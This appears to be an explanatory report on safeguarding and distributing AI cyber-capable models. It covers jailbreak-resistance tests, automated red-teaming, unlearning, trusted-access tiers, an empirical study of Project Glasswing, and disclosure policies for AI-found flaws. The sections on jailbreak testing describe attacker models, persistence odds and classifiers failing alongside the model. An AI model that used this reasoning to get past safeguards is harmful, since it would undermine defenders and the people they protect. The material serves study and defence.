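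A second check can also reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose a slower model reviews everything the classifier blocked, releasing 90% of the harmless requests and keeping 95% of the malicious ones blocked. The system now blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly five for each malicious one, but it lets through about 60 malicious requests, up from 10. A developer worried mostly about a single catastrophic attack might reasonably reject that trade-off, while one more concerned about frustrating the programmers who use its model might accept it. The example also shows why a developer shouldn't suspend accounts automatically after one blocked request, since nearly all the people suspended would be innocent.

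### What the tests measured

Astra's best-known result is that it refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs these fixed tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in normal use. Other AI models write the prompts, with instructions to get past GPT models, and OpenAI chose prompts that could beat earlier versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is therefore weak evidence of how often it helps attackers in practice.

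The choice of prompts may also make Astra look more resistant than it is, because OpenAI trained it against attacks from similar sources. OpenAI checks for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to produce training data. Astra still refused at high rates, which is decent evidence that it has learned more than how to refuse specific attacks from its training, although the attackers all came from OpenAI.

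A refusal rate of 91.5% means 8.5% of the attempts worked. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and an 83% chance in twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests probably fail every time and others work repeatedly, so this is only a rough guide to how much persistence helps. OpenAI measures persistence more directly in a second test, where the attacker reads the model's replies and changes its approach. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

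The classifiers should stop some of what the model lets through. If they caught 99% of the successful jailbreaks, fewer than one attempt in a thousand would get past both layers. But a disguise that fools the model may well fool the classifiers too, and then more attempts would get through than multiplying the percentages suggests. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

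Another set of results helps separate the effect of trained refusals from that of the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the programme's Blue tier removes the surrounding safeguards but keeps the trained refusals. OpenAI measured how often models complete advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting round a login. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

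So on these requests the trained refusals did almost all the blocking. The surrounding safeguards matter more in everyday defensive work. When OpenAI removed them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both completed 100% of its tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. These results suggest that the classifiers mainly restrict work the model would otherwise do, including much of what defenders need. The test of advanced requests measured usefulness to vetted professionals, not resistance to jailbreaks, so the results do not show that the classifiers are useless against attackers.

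Models for those professionals need a different kind of protection, since refusing to build an exploit would defeat their purpose. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced the company's newest specialist model on 5 November, says that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. A test of such a model has to measure whether it attacks only the systems it has permission to attack, and a high refusal rate would count against the model.

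Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, and later found the same for Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise cyber work when nobody is trying to hide it. Testing them against people who do try to hide it requires red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. One A100 would take about 80 years to do that much work. OpenAI said it would keep searching after release. It described its aim as making malicious use at scale harder, which is more modest than preventing it.

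A good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good one for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both new models and adjusted how they handle high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in detail, credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considered the problem only partly mitigated. The models were also OpenAI's most capable yet at cyber tasks, which made a successful jailbreak more valuable.

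### Removing the knowledge instead

All of these safeguards leave the dangerous ability in the model and try to control its use. Some researchers are trying to remove the ability, which could also help if someone stole the weights. The most direct method is to use classifiers or keyword searches to remove documents such as detailed descriptions of attacks from the training data.

Filtering is poorly suited to cybersecurity because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it. In the earlier hospital program example, a model that can spot the missing length check can also predict that an overlong file will spill into memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use content would make a model much less useful for legitimate work. A model can also develop a dangerous ability from harmless material. For example, it might work out an attack on a browser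 from general knowledge of how browsers handle memory.

A second approach, called unlearning, tries to remove or suppress unwanted knowledge after a model has been trained. Researchers may train the model on new data meant to overwrite that knowledge while keeping everything else, or they may change how the model organises and accesses the unwanted knowledge, which is closer to disabling it than deleting it. Neither method is reliable so far. Someone with access to the weights may be able to restore the lost ability by retraining the model on a small dataset, and the model may reconstruct it from related knowledge that remains. Users can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

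Researchers are also exploring distillation, which uses a larger model to train a smaller one, as a way to pass on only the abilities that a particular job requires. A hospital might get a model that is excellent at diagnosis but contains little information about weapons. In cyber, the equivalent would presumably be a model that could repair code but not attack it. This faces the same problem as filtering, because repairing and attacking code require overlapping knowledge. Developers would also have to build and maintain many specialised models, and it is unclear how well the method would keep users from rebuilding the missing abilities.

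The Forum classes unlearning and distillation as exploratory and says developers rely more on post-deployment measures, which they can implement and test more reliably. OpenAI's cautious setting for higher-risk accounts changes only which requests Astra refuses. It doesn't remove the model's dual-use knowledge, which a good enough jailbreak could still reach.

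## Who should get the strongest cyber models?

Uniform safeguards block much of the work defenders need to do, so developers have begun to vary them by user. Under trusted access, people who pass a check get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does. Policy researchers use a broader term, differential access, for any way of distributing a model's abilities that gives defenders an advantage over attackers.

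### Promoting, managing or denying access

A developer that promotes access tries to get the model to as many defenders as it can. It might publish the weights, subsidise use or help particular organisations use the model. Promoting access makes most sense for abilities that attackers can already get from open-weight models, because withholding them would mainly hurt defenders. The developer gives up much of its ability to notice misuse and cannot take back weights it has published.

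Under managed access, a developer sorts users into tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get a model with few safeguards. A small security firm might get help proving that a flaw is real but no help planning an attack on a named target, and everyone else would get the ordinary product. Managed access suits abilities that could do serious harm but that many defenders need. But somebody has to check the applicants and enforce the tiers, and the defenders with the fewest resources may struggle most with the application.

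Under denial by default, only a handful of organisations can use the strongest cyber models. This is easiest to justify when a model would let a small criminal group attack like a well-funded state, or would find and exploit flaws faster than software makers could repair them. A developer or government could also keep such a model to itself and offer test attacks on other organisations' systems as a service. The main danger is that a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent while most defenders have no experience with such models.

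The choice also depends on how many people rely on the defender and how well it can use and guard a powerful model. Operating system makers do well on both counts. A water utility matters a lot to its town but may have nobody who could run the model, so it might gain more from a security company with access working on its behalf. Independent bug hunters could use the model right away, but there are thousands of them and a developer would struggle to oversee them all. They are likely to be among the first to lose access when a model becomes more dangerous.

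### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first came close to denying access by default. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work on their own and open-source software. As Mosk recounts, the twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

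On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

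Anthropic never presented the small group with access as permanent. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but it was not serving them yet because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. By late August it was offering the cyber abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through security companies' products. It had also set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.

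### How Anthropic vets defenders now

In October Anthropic moved to managed access. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models, now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
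| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower because of demand | None |

In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for access, although the Defense tier keeps more of the cyber safeguards than the other two tiers.

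Individuals verify their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and they describe their security work. Organisations supply their registration details. A company that wants Red Team Access must also show that it does this kind of work. An established testing firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a professional accreditation or a recent CVE entry that credits the firm. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and either a document or a client reference from the past year. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

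Applicants must also protect their accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December it will require a phishing-resistant form of this and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic relies partly on applicants to attest that these controls are in place, but its software enforces some of them. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the user limit for a higher tier, all of its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

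Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and people review the alerts from its automated systems. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping any of their data. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data are prohibited in every tier. Members may work only on their own systems or on independent bug hunting unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. In an approved managed service, the customer gets finished reports or patches and never prompts the model.

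### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI argued for wider access from the start. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an early scheme, from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, with automated monitoring for suspicious activity and an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more permissive models. OpenAI extended the scheme on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

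In practice OpenAI also chose who got access first, initially limiting its more permissive model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days after Matin's remark, the company wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said the model was roughly on a par with Mythos. In June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI added a partner programme for security companies that protect other organisations.

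The scheme is now part of Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as malware analysis and code review. Daybreak Red is for authorised test attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and it gives access to the specialist Cyber models. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the extra access for particular users or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest Cyber model, needs a further approval and accepts programming requests only from approved network addresses.

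OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside its other safeguards. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that individual members had to switch to hardware-backed passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords, by 1 September or lose their extra access. If a third party makes a claim over use of the access that broke the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. This liability gives members a strong reason to guard their accounts, but it could also deter small charities.

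Although Anthropic began with the narrower scheme, it now accepts individual applicants for Mythos with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI offers individual applicants only Daybreak Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among its members, whereas Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the abilities or repurpose them.

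### The case for a small circle

Every new member adds employees and contractors who could misuse their access, and passwords that someone could steal. Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 members, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5%. With 2,000, roughly the number of organisations and workspaces OpenAI had approved by September, it is about 86%. The real risk per member is unknown, and it probably rises as a scheme reaches organisations with weaker security.

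Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, when the project was at its smallest, and were still using the model regularly two weeks later. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, and the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. The episode supports keeping membership small, since more members would mean more vendors. It also shows that limiting membership is poor protection if nobody notices an intruder for two weeks. The developer can still cut off an intruder who gets in this way, which it could not do if the weights were stolen.

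Giving access to a small group can also protect many people outside it. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation's developers repair a flaw, the fix can reach a hospital that never applied for access. An AI developer with limited staff for vetting and support could reasonably start with the maintainers of the most widely used software.

### The case for a wide one

That argument works less well for weaknesses in the hospital's own network. An operating system maker won't find a forgotten account there, or a flaw in a booking program the hospital commissioned ten years ago. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, the intruders used a remote login without multi-factor authentication. Someone has to examine each organisation's systems to find problems like this.

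It is less clear that this requires the strongest models. A forgotten account is easy to spot once someone looks, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of this autumn's attacks. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. Many small organisations may find it harder to get a person who can run the tool and act on its findings than to get the tool itself.

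OpenAI's largest commitment partly reflects this. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion over about six months for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others with small budgets. The support consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. One part is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. The pilot includes hands-on help. OpenAI did not say how many organisations would take part in the first round, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

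Independent researchers have a stronger claim to the best models because they are skilled enough to use them and search code that large companies ignore. Many earn their living from bug bounties, so they are at a disadvantage when only the software makers can use a model. They also have the least bargaining power when something goes wrong. Five researchers lost their trusted access to OpenAI's models over the summer because of what the company called a technical error, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

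### The defender's window

Both camps appeal to a defender's window, a limited period in which defenders have better AI than most attackers. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The signatories of the August letter warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated "in the coming months". If defenders find and fix old flaws during this window, attackers who later get comparable models will have fewer left to find.

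This reasoning assumes that defenders can find and fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones, which is plausible for old, stable code but less so for a product that changes every week. It also assumes that fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. A hospital that installs patches six months late could be worse off after many flaws are published.

The window argument does not settle how many people should have access. People worried about leaks can argue that limiting access to a small group keeps the window open longer, but people worried about hospitals can reply that defenders without access cannot benefit from it. If Anthropic's forecast was right, restricting access was most useful in the first months, and Anthropic should have loosened the restriction as rivals caught up, which is roughly what it has done. The companies urging defenders to hurry also sell the models,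 but the NCSC and the other Five Eyes agencies, which do not sell them, have given similar warnings.

### What happened to the firms that got Mythos

The best evidence on Glasswing comes from Mosk, who used public records to study what firms with early access disclosed, how fast they repaired flaws and what attackers did. The treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from access throughout. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms from other countries, but only up to May, because some of them may have joined in the June expansion. A further test added Russian firms, but they had only ten recorded vulnerabilities in the period, so it provides very little evidence about Russia.

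Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If the partners' disclosures had tripled while Chinese firms' disclosures rose by half, the method would attribute a doubling to access. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed, and access is 1 for a partner once it officially has Mythos and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft selling more software than a router maker, and the month effect absorbs changes common to all the firms. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm per month from a starting average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even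 more, by about 150%. When Mosk pretended that the project had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

When the partners are compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the estimate is only 0.339, an increase of about 40%. That comparison covers just the first two months after launch, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also much smaller than it later became. The 120% figure still depends on Chinese firms being a fair guide to what the partners would have done without Mythos. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow stricter disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that the rules or their enforcement changed around the launch.

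Mythos probably caused only part of the increase directly. Its clearest effect is in the flaws found by the partners' own teams, which rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, but these account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people and teams with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other organisations with access to it, and others may have used public AI models.

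The surge in reports did not measurably slow repairs. Mosk tracked flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme, had reported to software makers. The partners fixed them at least as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who had no access to Mythos, also kept pace. But the data include only flaws that someone eventually disclosed, and Anthropic said its partners had found thousands more that they had not disclosed. There could be a long queue of unrepaired flaws that the study does not include.

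Mosk also followed the outside researchers credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese firms' code. Their overall activity did not change. This shift spread some of the benefit to firms without Mythos, which strengthens the case for limiting access to a small group. The change was modest in absolute terms, however. A typical researcher who specialised in the partners' code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

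Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the partners' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. The share can fall because a company discloses more flaws. If it discloses 200 and attackers use 4, the share is 2%. If it then discloses 440 and attackers still use 4, the share drops below 1%, though no attack has been prevented. The study therefore gives no evidence that Glasswing reduced attacks, and Mosk calls the fall in the share only "suggestive".

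The flat number is still good news, because a widely used system for predicting exploitation rated the extra flaws as dangerous as earlier ones, yet attackers do not seem to have exploited them, at least within three months. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, though they do rule out a doubling. If Mythos is removing flaws that attackers would have found later, the benefit should take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of this summer's zero-day exploits before the launch.

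These results have limits. Anthropic chose the partners, which include some of the best security teams in the world, so a county hospital might gain much less. The Chinese firms had weaker AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over those tools, not the effect of using AI at all. Mosk's data cover only disclosed flaws and don't show whether users installed the patches. The study also compares firms with and without access, so it cannot show whether 2,000 members would have done more good, or more harm, than 50.

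### Which countries' firms come first

All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The June expansion reached organisations in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and several European countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, quoting TechCrunch, describes these countries as friendly to the US. None of the 14 countries it names is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further. Firms in China and Russia could not join. Anthropic's bar on companies with majority Chinese ownership dates from September 2025, seven months before Glasswing. Mosk argues that the restriction "works like an export control" even though a private company imposed it.

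Anthropic can reasonably defend its choice of partners, since it had to choose someone and would be responsible if a partner passed the model to a hostile intelligence service. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that a government could compel access among the reasons for turning an organisation down. In China that risk has a basis in law. Mosk notes that since 2021, technology companies there have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days. A Chinese firm that used Mythos on its own code would have to tell the state about each flaw, quite possibly before a fix existed.

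But people also use software from excluded countries elsewhere. In Mosk's data, many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in routers and cameras from brands such as Tenda and TOTOLINK. Criminals infect these devices and combine them into large networks. If the maker of a router cannot use the best tools, a family in Spain that owns one is less safe, and so are the targets of attacks launched from it. Researchers elsewhere could search the products with Mythos and report what they find, so that the manufacturer would not need access to the model. They would need an incentive, such as a bounty, and the manufacturer would still have to write the patch.

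Anthropic describes no way to appeal its access decisions to anyone outside the company. It publishes its criteria in general terms, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An elected government that decided which hospitals to protect first would have to answer to voters and courts, while Anthropic answers mainly to its owners and customers. Its first partners included some of the largest technology companies.

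Government involvement is of limited help with this for people outside the United States. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wanted the top tier would have to tell an American company, working with American officials, what it needs to test. It would also know that the US government had already ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to a version of Mythos in June. A country in that position has good reason to want its own defensive model, even a weaker one.

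## How should software flaws found by AI be disclosed and fixed?

Finding a software flaw with AI does no good until someone fixes it. Finders usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish the flaw after a fix or an agreed deadline. The practice developed around human researchers, who found serious flaws slowly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

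### From private report to publication

In the earlier example, a researcher privately reported a missing length check in a program that hospitals use to exchange scans, and the maker released a patch. A good report lists the affected versions and the steps that reproduce the flaw, and ideally suggests a fix. The maker's engineers confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is before they write the patch. They usually also publish an advisory telling hospitals to update. Later, the researcher publishes the technical details so that other programmers can avoid the mistake and defenders can check whether anyone used the flaw to attack them.

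Two international standards describe how software makers should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as how a company receives reports and what it puts in an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Neither sets a date for making a flaw public. Finders set their own deadlines, because a maker under no pressure might leave a flaw unfixed for years. By convention they publish after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first, according to Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

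A disclosure deadline only works if software makers believe the finder will keep to it. Google kept to its 90-day deadline in 2015 when it published a flaw in Microsoft's software, which started a public quarrel, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

### How Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ

Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, three days apart. The table compares their rules with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which dates from September 2025.

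| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | None | None specified |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without the maker's consent |
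| Extra time | 14 days, if the maker is making progress | 14 days, if the maker is making progress | Rare exceptions | Open-ended |
| Maker does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | Publishes at the deadline | May publish |

Suppose the maker of the hospital program releases its patch on day 47. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which Google dropped on 13 November, details of the flaw would have come out 30 days later, on day 77. Under the current rule, they come out on day 90. Under the 30-day rule planned for 2028, they would come out 17 days before the patch. Under Anthropic's new rule, they would also come out before the patch if the flaw were serious, even with the 14-day extension. OpenAI would probably wait for the maker to agree before publishing them.

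Google no longer waits after a patch to publish a flaw's details, because the patch itself now reveals the flaw. Someone can give a model the old and new versions of a program, ask what changed, and get an attack that works on anyone who has not yet updated. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If that is right, holding back the details mostly gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still waits 30 days, which makes sense if some attackers cannot yet work out an attack from the patch alone. Google also chose a fixed date because it had too many reports to keep negotiating with software makers over whether each flaw was really fixed.

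The two companies also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives software makers less time to fix serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That argument is sound, but severity does affect how much harm an attacker could do, so Anthropic's rule seems better suited to a maker that cannot fix everything at once.

OpenAI saw the growth in AI-found flaws as a reason to give software makers more time to fix them. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), it said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve properly. The policy still lets OpenAI publish a flaw without the maker's consent in several situations, including when it thinks the maker is unlikely to act. Makers therefore face less pressure from OpenAI but cannot tell when it will publish.

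Google has also tried to help companies further along the supply chain. A chip company might fix its driver long before phone makers that use the driver send the fix to their customers. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the maker's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis expected this to give attackers no material help, because the notices would include no technical details. That has become harder to believe since July 2025. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A product's name is a weak clue, but it tells attackers which product to examine with a model.

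### What happened to 6,202 suspected flaws

The fullest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic, which used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the scans had turned up 23,019 possible flaws. The table tracks those the model estimated to be high or critical severity.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
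| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the findings that were checked, 91% were real flaws but only 62% were of high or critical severity, so the model often overrated how serious a flaw was. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones, so the estimate is too high if reviewers started with the most convincing findings.

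People had checked only 28% of the serious findings by late May. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. For each finding, a reviewer had to reproduce the fault, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report.

The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked in this way. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send findings straight to them, and it had sent 1,129 unchecked ones, 175 of which the model rated high or critical. Excluding those 175, Anthropic had reported about 355 serious flaws after a check. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

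The next delay was in patching. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that figure may be too low if it leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes. Anthropic says the number of patches is also low because many of the reports were recent and because it may have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. But it accepts that it was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

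Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix on average, but the difference in speed supports Anthropic's explanation that a company can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually requires a private report and a volunteer with spare time.

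Newer totals on Anthropic's public dashboard, as of 2 November, cover all severities and all Claude models, so they are not directly comparable with the May table. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported, though the count may omit some patches.

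The dashboard also shows that 3,225 of the reports, or 63%, went directly from Anthropic to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms. Its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding the company reports. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's staff did the checking, but that gives weaker assurance than an outside firm's review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* adds that the company lowered three of its totals in November, partly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers may therefore have received the same flaw from Anthropic twice.

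Anthropic lets outsiders check that it has not rewritten a finding between listing it and releasing the details. While the flaw is still secret, it publishes a hash of the finding, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the underlying document. It publishes the document once the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare. This method does not prove when Anthropic made the finding, because the listed date comes from the company's own records, and it cannot reveal findings that Anthropic never listed.

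Anthropic has been less strict about its own deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious flaws. It may have hesitated because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect the deadline to slip.

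### More reports than maintainers can handle

Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written reports before Anthropic began sending its reports. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find flaws in a program and forward the answer, which may describe a fault that does not exist or that no attacker could reach. This takes the sender a few minutes, but the maintainer may need hours to be sure the report is wrong.

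Volunteer maintainers can still lack the time to fix flaws when most of the reports they receive are accurate. For example, a volunteer who has ten hours a week for security and needs two hours to check a report can check five reports a week. If one report in ten is real, the volunteer finds one real flaw every two weeks and spends most of the time on false reports. Raising the share to nine in ten means the volunteer confirms four or five flaws a week, but checking still takes all ten hours and leaves no time for repairs.

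Some recipients have responded by asking senders for more evidence. Anthropic's own bug bounty requires people to validate each flaw and supply a working demonstration, and the company may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. This filter is sensible, but a small project that applied it might lose reports from people who had found a real flaw but could not build an exploit. Ignoring AI-written reports altogether would be worse. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's computer from elsewhere. This could partly reflect where people have pointed the models, but the reason hardly matters to a maintainer deciding what to read first.

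AI companies offer maintainers several kinds of help. Anthropic, for example, supports Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. Anthropic also tries to include a patch with each report and promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Eligible maintainers can get six months of Claude Ultra, a paid plan, for free. Maintainers of critical projects can apply for OSS Scanner, which scans their code with Anthropic's strongest models at no cost.

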